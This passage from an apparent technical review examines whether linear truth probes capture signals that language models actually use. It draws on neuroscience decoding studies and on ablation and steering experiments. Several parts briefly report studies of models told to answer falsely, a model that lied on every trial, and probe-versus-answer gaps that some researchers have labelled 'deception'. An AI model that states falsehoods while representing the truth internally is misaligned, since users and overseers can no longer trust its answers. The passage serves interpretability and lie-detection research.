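Grootswagers and colleagues warn that a failure on the second test doesn't prove that the brain ignores the information. The brain might pool signals over a larger area than their clusters, or use the information for a different task. The counts also depend on statistical power, and with only 27 animate pictures in the second set, the test could easily have missed a real correlation.

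Passing the test doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either, because large or colourful objects might be both easier to sort and further from the boundary. Grootswagers and colleagues also found correlations in mid-level visual areas, but they suggest that the brain might not read these areas directly, because later areas that it does read could preserve their geometry. Ritchie and colleagues raised the same objection to simpler links with behaviour, and it also applies to their own proposal.

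### The case for linear decoders

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, whose earlier writing Ritchie and colleagues criticise, has explained what he thinks decoding can show in two reviews. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) favours linear decoders mainly because they fail when information is present but in the wrong format. A linear decoder could learn to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using activity in the retina, since the two images produce different patterns. But it would probably fail on photographs of other cats and dogs, because the retinal patterns for the two categories are too entangled for a linear decoder to separate. If a linear decoder succeeds on new photographs using activity in a later area, the brain has partly separated the categories by that stage, and a neuron that receives enough of that area's output could extract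 the category in one step. Neuroscientists call information in this format "explicit".

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, say that researchers who call decodable information an explicit representation tacitly assume that later neurons use it. In their view, a pattern of activity represents something only if later neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour, and experimenters can test this by manipulating the activity.

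Both sides therefore agree that decoding information from the brain does not show that the brain uses it, but they disagree about whether it shows that the brain could. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors say it does if the decoder is linear, and Ritchie and colleagues disagree. For fMRI, Ritchie and colleagues have the stronger case, since no neuron takes voxels as its input. A decoder's success with voxels may depend on how blood flow or the scanner blends the signals of many thousands of cells. The argument for linear decoders works better with recordings from individual neurons, and better still with language models.

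### What later layers read

In a transformer, later layers read the same vector that the probe reads. Each layer first rescales the residual stream and then multiplies it by fixed matrices of weights. In the simplest design, a hidden unit in the next layer computes

$$a_k = \phi(r_k \cdot \tilde h),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled activation, $r_k$ is the unit's own weight vector and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. So the unit begins with the same operation as a linear probe, and a weighted sum that works for the probe is one that a unit could compute.

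But training has already fixed the unit's weights. Let $\delta$ be the average difference between the rescaled activations of true and false statements. The average input to unit $k$ differs between true and false statements by $r_k \cdot \delta$, which can be zero even if a probe with other weights is accurate. An attention head, which copies information from one token position to another, can be unaffected by most dimensions of the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head copies a vector of 128 numbers computed from 4,096, so at least 3,968 dimensions contribute nothing to it.

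A test that looks for units whose weights respond to $\delta$ is too easy to pass. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, more than three times the number of entries in the activation, so barring an exact coincidence, any direction, even a random one, changes the input of some of them. That change may not affect a unit's output. For example, if a unit turns negative numbers into zero and truth raises its input from −5 to −4, its output stays at zero.

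The nonlinear steps also let later layers use information that a linear probe can't decode. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a strong signal shows whether a city and a country belong together. The activations also differ between plain and negated statements. No weighted sum of these two signals gives the truth of both kinds of statement, but one nonlinear step can, by reversing the first signal when the statement contains "not". So even if a linear truth probe fails on a mixture of plain and negated statements, the next layer may still be able to compute whether they are true.

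If a signal is linearly decodable from one layer of a transformer, the next layer could use it, though it may not have the weights to do so. fMRI decoding doesn't show even that the rest of the brain could use the signal. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could decode a property inserted at random into half of the inputs, so a network can carry decodable information that is irrelevant to its task.

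### Matching the probe to the model's answers

A language model doesn't take longer over a hard question when it has to answer in one word, so it has no reaction times to predict. It does give a probability for each answer, which serves the same purpose. A researcher can therefore ask whether the probe's scores follow the model's answers from one statement to the next:

1. Choose statements that the model sometimes judges wrongly, ask it whether each is true, and record the log-odds it gives to "yes" over "no".
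2. Fit a truth probe on other statements and score these ones.
3. Among the true statements alone, and then among the false ones, check whether higher probe scores go with higher log-odds.
4. On the statements the model gets wrong, count how often the probe sides with the model and how often with the label.

Step 3 treats true and false statements separately because any two accurate measures of truth will correlate over the whole dataset. Grootswagers and colleagues separated animate and inanimate pictures in the same way.

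Suppose the model and the probe are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 statements. How often they agree still depends on whether they make the same errors. If their errors are unrelated, the probe will be wrong on about 10 of the model's 100 errors, and the two will agree on about 820 statements. If the probe detects exactly the signal that determines the model's answers, it will be wrong on all 100, and the two will agree on every statement.

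The second result would be better evidence of readout, but it would make the probe useless for catching the model's mistakes. A probe catches a mistake when it disagrees with the model's answer and is right, and in those cases the signal it detects did not determine the answer.

The choice of training labels matters here too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that most decoders work backwards, from brain activity to the stimulus that caused it. A decoder that predicts the person's response follows the same order as the brain's own processing, but they say such studies are rare. It is easy to train a probe on a language model's responses instead of the true answers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an option in a multiple-choice question is correct according to the model. Comparing such a probe with one trained on the true answers could show whether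 the two sets of labels lead to different directions in the model's activations, if the model makes enough mistakes for the labels to differ.

### Why probes and answers disagree

Researchers have often found that probes are slightly more accurate than a model's own answers, and some have suggested that the model "knows" the truth but says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this explanation on the early language models GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions taken from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). They compared the model's preferred answer with that of a linear probe, which read the last layer's activation after the question and a candidate answer.

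| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. They reserve "deception" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, without claiming that these cases involve intent.

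Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for most of the disagreements. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many confident errors. The models' own answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each experiment, and they think a better prompt would probably change the result.

Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. Training on labelled examples calibrates a probe's confidence and sets its threshold, but the model's own answers get no such adjustment. In an extreme case, a model might answer "yes" to every claim but give "yes" a higher probability when the claim is true. Its answers would be 50% accurate on a balanced dataset, while a probe could score 100% using the same signal and a better threshold. Comparing AUROCs instead of accuracies avoids mistaking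 this gap for evidence that the model is hiding something.

When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL the same kind of help by fine-tuning it on correct question–answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was still more accurate by 1.7%.

The last column of the table gives results for a weighted average of the model's probability and the probe's. On SciQ, the average beat both, so the model's answers must have drawn on some information that the probe missed. This counts against the view that the probe reads what the model really knows.

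Later studies have tried to decode the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) fitted probes to predict the first digit of either the model's answer or the true sum, and both kinds were more than 90% accurate. The probes might have been adding the numbers in the question themselves, but the paper considers this unlikely because they succeeded only in deeper layers. It suggests instead that the probes clean up a noisy signal that the model fails to decode fully. However, probes that did the addition might also succeed only in deeper layers, because the model may need several layers to move the numbers to the position the probe reads. If the model were usually right, the two labels would usually match and high accuracy on one would mean high accuracy on the other, so the more important measure is the probes' accuracy on sums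 the model gets wrong.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a task with about 50 candidate answers. When the model chose the wrong candidate, a probe on the last layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". The large number of candidates makes this more convincing than a similar result on yes-or-no questions would be. With only two answers, the correct one is always the opposite of the model's error, so a probe fitted on errors alone could score 100% by detecting the answer the model is about to give and reversing it.

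The broadest comparison, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), covers fifteen models. For each model and dataset, it takes the half of the items on which the model is most confident and compares the AUROC of a truth probe with that of the model's own confidence. On Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, a logistic-regression probe had a higher AUROC than confidence for all fifteen models, and a difference-of-means probe did for eleven. On TruthfulQA, where the models were wrong on 39% of these confident items, both kinds of probe had a higher AUROC than confidence for every model, with median leads of 0.18 and 0.30.

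These leads show that the probes add information to the model's stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, some of that information may come from the wording of the answers, which partly gives away the labels. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) also finds cases where a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, but it warns that a probe's accuracy can come from features that the model ignores when it produces its answer.

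Even close agreement between a probe's scores and a model's answers would not show that the model uses the signal the probe detects. Obscure statements might independently produce both weak probe scores and uncertain answers. Near the last layer, the probe may be detecting an answer that the model has already computed. To find out whether the answer depends on the signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

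## What a probe's weight vector shows

A linear probe's weight vector is a direction in activation space, but it need not be the direction along which the model encodes truth, and the entries with the largest weights need not be the ones that encode it. Neuroscientists have often interpreted brain decoders as if their weights did show where the brain encodes information. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that this interpretation can be badly wrong, and warns that a surgeon who used a decoder's weights to decide where to cut might cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones.

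### Weights and patterns

Their simplest example has two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest, $s$, along with a much stronger distractor, $d$, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, which gives $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Its weights are $(1, -1)$. Channel 2 contains no signal, but it gets a weight of the same magnitude as channel 1 because subtracting it cancels the distractor.

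Suppose $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $d$ is noise with a standard deviation of 3. Channel 1 alone then has an AUROC of 0.68 and channel 2 alone has 0.5, but their difference has an AUROC of 1.

To find out where the signal appears, one has to ask how much each channel changes when the signal rises by one unit. Haufe and colleagues call the answer the activation pattern, and compute it from the weights:

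$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

For $M$ channels and $K$ extracted signals, $W$ is the $M \times K$ matrix of weights, with one column for each signal. The vector of extracted signals is $\hat s = W^\top x$. $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ are the covariance matrices of the channels and the extracted signals, and the columns of $A$ are the patterns. A truth probe extracts one signal, its score, so $W$ is the weight vector $w$, $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the variance of the scores, and $A$ is a vector $a$.

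The formula is easy to derive for one signal. With all averages set to zero, write the data as $x = a\hat s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is everything in the data that is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ gives $\text{Cov}(x, \hat s) = a\,\text{Var}(\hat s)$. But $\hat s = w^\top x$, so $\text{Cov}(x, \hat s)$ also equals $\Sigma_x w$, and therefore

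$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\text{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

In the two-channel example, let $s$ and $d$ be uncorrelated, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The extracted signal is $s$ itself, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. It correctly shows the signal in channel 1 only.

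A channel can also contain the signal and get no weight. If channel 1 is $s$ and channel 2 is $s + d$, where $d$ is noise, the best decoder uses only channel 1. Its weights are $(1, 0)$, but the pattern is $(1, 1)$.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels containing a signal, a stronger distractor and noise, and fitted logistic regressions to 100 of these datasets. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and at 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the penalty. After the transformation, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. All the decoders put large weights on a group of channels that contained only the distractor and noise. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have been statistically significant.

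A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because when a signal is spread over many channels, a decoder can extract it from only a few.

### What this means for a truth probe

An entry that tracks sentence length could act like channel 2. If length also affects an entry that carries truth, the probe can subtract the length entry to remove that effect, which gives the length entry a large weight. A list of the entries with the largest weights can therefore include entries that are not truth neurons. The same applies to probes fitted on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many rarely active features.

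The pattern is a better guide to where the signal appears, but that signal is whatever the probe detects, which may not be truth. If the true statements are also the familiar ones, the pattern will include entries that carry only familiarity. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated processes, and they suggest checking a decoder's accuracy before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

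### When the pattern is the difference of means

For some probes, the transformation gives back the difference between the class means, $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, which is the direction that Marks and Tegmark use as a probe. The clearest case is the covariance-corrected version of that probe, known as linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the covariance of all the activations together is $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \tfrac14 \delta\delta^\top$. The pattern is then proportional to

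$$\Sigma_x w = \delta + \tfrac14\,\delta\,\big(\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta\big) = \Big(1 + \tfrac14\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\Big)\,\delta.$$

The bracket is a number, so the pattern points along $\delta$. Ordinary least-squares regression on the labels gives the same result. Logistic regression does too when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance, the conditions under which Marks and Tegmark prove that its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. In these cases, a researcher can get the pattern by subtracting one class mean from the other, without training a probe.

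Real truth probes rarely meet these conditions. Many have fewer statements than activation entries, so they need a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights of the discriminant become $(\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, and the pattern becomes proportional to

$$\Sigma_x(\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta.$$

The pattern of a penalised probe keeps a fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the difference between the means along a principal direction of the activations with variance $v$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 99% of the difference where the variance is 100 and 1% where the variance is 0.01. The pattern is therefore biased towards directions in which activations vary a lot.

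Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested whether the difference of means or a linear classifier's weights came closer to a concept's true direction in image-recognition networks, where they could control the concept. For example, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and took the change in a network's activations as the true direction for "timestamp". The difference of means aligned better with the true direction in every convolutional layer of one network and on all three of their controlled datasets, while the classifier separated the images better. This test is much harder to run for truth, because nobody can make a false sentence true without changing something else, such as a name or a "not".

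### Equal scores from different directions

Two probes can give statements nearly the same scores even if their weight vectors are almost at right angles. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes with a cosine that accounts for the covariance of the activations. The pattern doesn't have this ambiguity, because it depends on the weights only through the scores.

In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why that cosine tracks a probe's AUROC on a new dataset so closely. Let $z$ be the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the classes are balanced and the reference probe, fitted on the new dataset, separates them very well, then

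$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{z}{\sqrt{4 + z^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92, and the cosine from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71. Both curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Across three models and 24 datasets, a straight-line fit explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. But when the reference probe was a difference of means, the fit on the main data fell from 98% to 79%. The cosine therefore has to use weights optimised to separate the classes, and the difference of means is not generally the optimal choice.

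### Steering along each direction

The choice between pattern and weights matters more when a researcher adds the direction to the activations. In the two-channel example, adding the pattern $(1, 0)$ raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $d$ unchanged. Adding the weights $(1, -1)$ turns the activation into $(s + d + 1,\; d - 1)$, which is equivalent to raising $s$ by 2 and lowering $d$ by 1. If $d$ were sentence length, later layers would receive the activation of a truer and shorter statement.

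This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference of means usually changed a model's answers more than logistic-regression weights did, even though the probes were about equally accurate. But the difference of means also moves the activation along every confound whose average differs between true and false statements.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Steering with the weights of linear probes, which were trained only to detect the concepts, scored an average of 0.098 out of 2. Only one direction-based method could compete with prompting and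 fine-tuning at steering, and Wu and colleagues had trained it jointly for detection and steering.

### Encoding models

Neither the weights nor the pattern shows how much of the activity has to do with truth. That takes an encoding model, which works in the opposite direction to a decoder. The usual measure of how badly it predicts the activity is the unexplained variance,

$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{total variation of the activity}}.$$

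An encoding model can include a variable and its confounds together. If leaving a variable out makes predictions on held-out data worse, that variable explains some activity that the others don't. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* that this partly addresses the worry that a feature is decodable only because it correlates with another. It also lets researchers rank variables. In one of their datasets of short sentences, sentence type (statement or question) separated BERT's activations more than any other feature did, in every layer. Tense mattered less, and its importance peaked in layer 5.

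Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found that the property they decoded more accurately from wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers, contributed less to predicting its activations. They decoded who was speaking and which speech sound was present in short frames of audiobook recordings. In the base model, the best layer for each gave 94.5% accuracy for the speaker and 70.3% for the sound (averaged over classes). They also predicted the activations from acoustic, phonetic, speaker, grammatical and word features. Leaving out the phonetic features increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity.

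They then fine-tuned the model to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upwards, leaving out the phonetic features barely changed the unexplained variance. Leaving out the speaker's identity raised it to nearly 1, the value for a model that predicts nothing. A decoder could still identify speech sounds from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy.

Larger sets of features tend to explain more, so comparisons between sets of different sizes need care. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word features from 100 dimensions to 25, the features kept only about 57% of their contribution on average. But a difference in size seems unlikely to explain a contrast as extreme as the one in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the omitted features with shuffled ones, which keeps the number of predictors the same, also gave similar results.

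### An encoding analysis of truth

An encoding model for truth would predict activations from each statement's truth, familiarity, negation, length and names. The test would be how much worse the predictions become without truth. The two-direction formula for negated statements is already a small encoding model, since it predicts the activation from truth, negation and their product. However, the shares that Poulis and colleagues reported for its two directions cover only the truth-related variance, so they don't show how much of the total variance truth accounts for.

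The dataset still has to separate truth from the variables that could be mistaken for it. If it contains only plain statements about cities, for example, removing truth from the encoding model won't worsen its predictions as long as the model still includes whether the city and country belong together. A linear encoding model can also miss nonlinear effects of the variables it includes, and it can attribute the effects of an omitted confound to truth.

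Truth can explain a small share of the variance in activations and still be an important signal, so even a perfect estimate of that share could be misleading. Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the average of every entry is 0.1 higher for true statements than for false ones. With equal numbers of each, truth explains 0.25% of the variance, and any single entry has an AUROC of only 0.53. But if a probe adds up all the entries, the averages of its output for true and false statements differ by $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$ standard deviations, which gives an AUROC above 0.9999.

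A hidden unit in the next layer could add up the entries in the same way, so a signal that accounts for 0.25% of the variance could still determine the model's answer. Conversely, a variable that accounts for much of the variance may have little effect if it lies along directions that later layers mostly don't use. For this reason, Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational. The encoding analysis can't show whether the phonetic content left in the top layers of their speaker-identification model affects its output.

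## Interventions on the decoded direction

If later layers use the signal that a truth probe detects, changing that signal should change the model's answers. Neuroscientists have run tests like this for decades by stimulating or silencing parts of the brain. Two experiments on monkeys show that the area whose activity best predicts a decision may not be the one the decision depends on.

### Stimulating MT and silencing LIP

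In both experiments, rhesus monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a pattern was moving in, and answered by looking at one of two targets. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, used a cloud of dots in which some percentage moved together while the rest flickered at random. They studied the motion-selective middle temporal area (MT, or V5). Neurons there that respond most strongly to the same direction are grouped in columns, so a weak electric current can excite mostly neurons tuned to one direction.

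Newsome and colleagues switched on such a current during a random half of the trials. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those, the current shifted the monkey's choices towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. At one site the current had the same effect as an extra 7.7% of the dots moving together, and at another it had the same effect as an extra 20.1%. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, the effect was much weaker or absent.

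Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing gradually rises or falls as evidence for a choice builds up. They first measured each neuron's choice probability, the AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from the neuron's firing when the stimulus stays the same. They then infused muscimol, which silences neurons, into one area or the other and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing.

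| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the area silenced | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT did, but silencing LIP barely affected those choices. The drug did have an effect in LIP. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often than before.

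### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers can make similar changes to a language model while it runs. Let $\hat u$ be a direction of length 1 in activation space, such as a truth probe's weight vector divided by its length. The three standard interventions replace an activation $h$ with a new one, $h'$, and let the later layers continue from there:

$$\text{ablation:}\quad h' = h - (\hat u \cdot h)\,\hat u$$

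$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha\,\hat u$$

$$\text{patching:}\quad h'_A = h_A + \big(\hat u \cdot (h_B - h_A)\big)\,\hat u$$

Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, much as muscimol silences a brain area. Steering adds a vector of size $\alpha$ along the direction, like the current in MT. Patching replaces the component along the direction in the model's run on statement A with the one from its run on statement B. Another common form of patching copies the whole activation.

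Ablation sets the value along the direction to zero, which may not be neutral. Suppose true statements have a value of about 5 and false ones about 3. Setting the value to zero for every statement makes them all look more false than any real false statement. Researchers can avoid this by setting the value to its average, which is 4 here.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced ablation as a test of probes in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They found that high probing accuracy does not mean the model uses the property to predict words.

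This test assumes that the ablation removes the whole property, but projecting out a probe's weight vector often leaves some of it behind. In the two-channel example, where $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers the signal $s$ perfectly. Projecting out that direction leaves both channels equal to $d + s/2$. The old probe now gives every activation a score of zero, but a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.59 with the same numbers as before. Projecting out the difference between the class means, which points along $(1, 0)$, leaves $(0, d)$, which contains no $s$.

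Real activations can behave the same way. *The Confidence Manifold* tries to erase the difference between correct and incorrect answers from the activations of Qwen2-7B, where a probe starts with an AUROC of 0.91. Removing 32 probe directions one after another lowers the AUROC to 0.75, while a method that searches for the best single direction to remove lowers it to 0.51. The paper concludes that the direction is "necessary", but this experiment only measured whether a probe could still detect correctness. It did not run the model on the erased activations to see whether its answers changed.

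### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to the activations will disrupt the output, so researchers compare the probe's direction with random ones. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers a model's storytelling, a random direction moved the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the greater strength, the learned direction pushed the outcome 34 points above the random direction's result or 25 below it. The paper acknowledges that a single random direction is a limited control. With 99 random directions, a researcher could compute a p-value as in a permutation test.

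A random direction is a fairer control for steering than for ablation. Steering with the same $\alpha$ moves the activation the same distance in any direction. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Ablating a random direction may therefore have no effect because it removes so little. A better control would remove about as much as ablating the probe's direction does.

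The researcher also has to check whether the direction simply promotes a word. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation $h$ with that token's vector, $u_t$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of "True" therefore exceeds that of "False" by $(u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}) \cdot h$. Adding $\alpha \hat u$ to the final activation changes this difference by $\alpha\,\hat u \cdot (u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}})$, which is the same for every statement, true or false. Steering along $u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}$ shows how much effect promoting the word alone can have.

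*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a different control for a direction that makes models refuse to answer. Forcing the model to begin its reply with the same opening, without changing the activations, reproduced the effect. The direction only selected the first token, and the rest of the refusal followed from it.

The model's output must also stay coherent under the intervention, because a model that produces gibberish has also stopped answering "True". The researcher must choose the direction, layer and strength using different examples from those used to measure the effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, steering along truth directions switched "True" and "False" answers in almost all cases, except in a Qwen model. The paper reports the combinations of layer and strength that switched the most answers, so a setting chosen in advance might switch fewer.

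### Removing a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B true and false statements and told it to judge them incorrectly. Their probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction $t_G$, which had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20. Ablating it switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18.1% of statements. So the decoded direction does affect the answers, despite the paper's title.

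To find out which parts of the direction matter, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation approximately as a sum of features, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i$ is how active it is. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely they align with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the lead of "True" over "False" is to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then subtracted sets of features from the activations.

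| Features removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did, but changed fewer of the model's answers. The gap in changed answers was smaller when the features were ranked on half the data and tested on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features switched 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only ones switched 8.5%.

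Part of the problem is that $|w \cdot d_i|$ ignores how active a feature is, so a feature that hardly ever fires can still rank highly. Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's actual scores, without using the model's output. Removing those features switched 17.6% of answers. The probe could therefore be used to find features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them.

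Removing the 16 shared features switched 86 of the model's 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. It switched 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model honest.

These figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 were true statements the model had answered correctly. This could mean that the features carry evidence about the statement rather than just favouring the word "True". But the instruction to answer incorrectly may have lowered the model's confidence in "True" on these statements, in which case a uniform push towards "False" would have switched them first.

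*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports a null result from ablating a truth probe in Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text. The model usually rejects a falsehood when the prompt states it openly and asks for the truth, but it is much more likely to accept one that a question presupposes, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

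They took 25 prompts on which the model had accepted a falsehood even though they could read the correct name from its intermediate activations. For each name, they computed the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it. They then ablated various directions in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again.

| Direction ablated | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
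| The false name | 11 | 22 |
| The correct name | 0 | 12 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| The truth probe | 0 | 3 |

Ablating the correct name's direction is a particularly good control, because it changed almost half the outputs without correcting any. To check that ablation removes what it should, Davide and Collovà also ablated this direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. This removed the correct name from 99 answers, compared with 3 when they ablated a random direction.

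They conclude that decoding truth from a model does not give control over the model's output. The experiment is weak evidence for this, partly because the probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where they ablated its direction.

A bigger problem is that the model had already accepted the falsehoods in these 25 prompts. The probe distinguishes prompts with true premises from prompts with false ones. If the model uses this signal to notice false premises, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods, so ablation would have corrected 0 of 25 even if the model relied heavily on the direction. A more informative test would ablate the direction on prompts where the model had rejected the falsehood and check whether the model then accepts it.

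### Pushing along a truth direction

*The Confidence Manifold* fits a probe on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and steers Qwen2-7B along the probe's weight vector while the model answers the other 617. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards incorrect answers, 56% without steering and 52% with the strongest push towards correct ones. The headline effect of 9.1 points is the difference between the two extremes. Steering along a random direction had an effect of −0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the probe had an effect of −0.3.

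In the paper, an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's list of correct answers than with its list of incorrect ones. In a separate test of the same model's free-form answers, this method and a language model judge often gave different results. Some of the 9.1 points could therefore come from changes in wording.

The paper also steered five other models, with effects between 2.8 and 10.0 points. The smallest effect was in Gemma-2-2B, where both control directions had larger effects in magnitude than the learned one: −3.1 for the random direction and −4.5 for the one at right angles. The paper subtracts −4.5 from the learned direction's 2.8 and reports a "specificity" of 7.3 points. But the sign of a control direction is arbitrary, and reversing the vector would turn −4.5 into +4.5, making the specificity −1.7. In the other five models, the learned direction clearly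 had the largest effect.

Other steering results are mixed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, positive and negative pushes along a correctness direction had much the same effect, and they switched only a few borderline answers. Ying and colleagues found that their narrow directions mostly strengthened answers that were already correct. Jayabahu found no effect from small pushes in two models, although one of them already lied on every trial tested.

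*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers a plausible explanation for its result. A model can always begin a refusal, so one direction is enough to cause it, but a correct answer requires a particular fact. This may also explain why steering switches "True" and "False" so easily in *How Context Shapes Truth*. One direction can supply the single bit needed to judge a statement already in the prompt, but not the name of Australia's capital.

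### When ablation changes nothing

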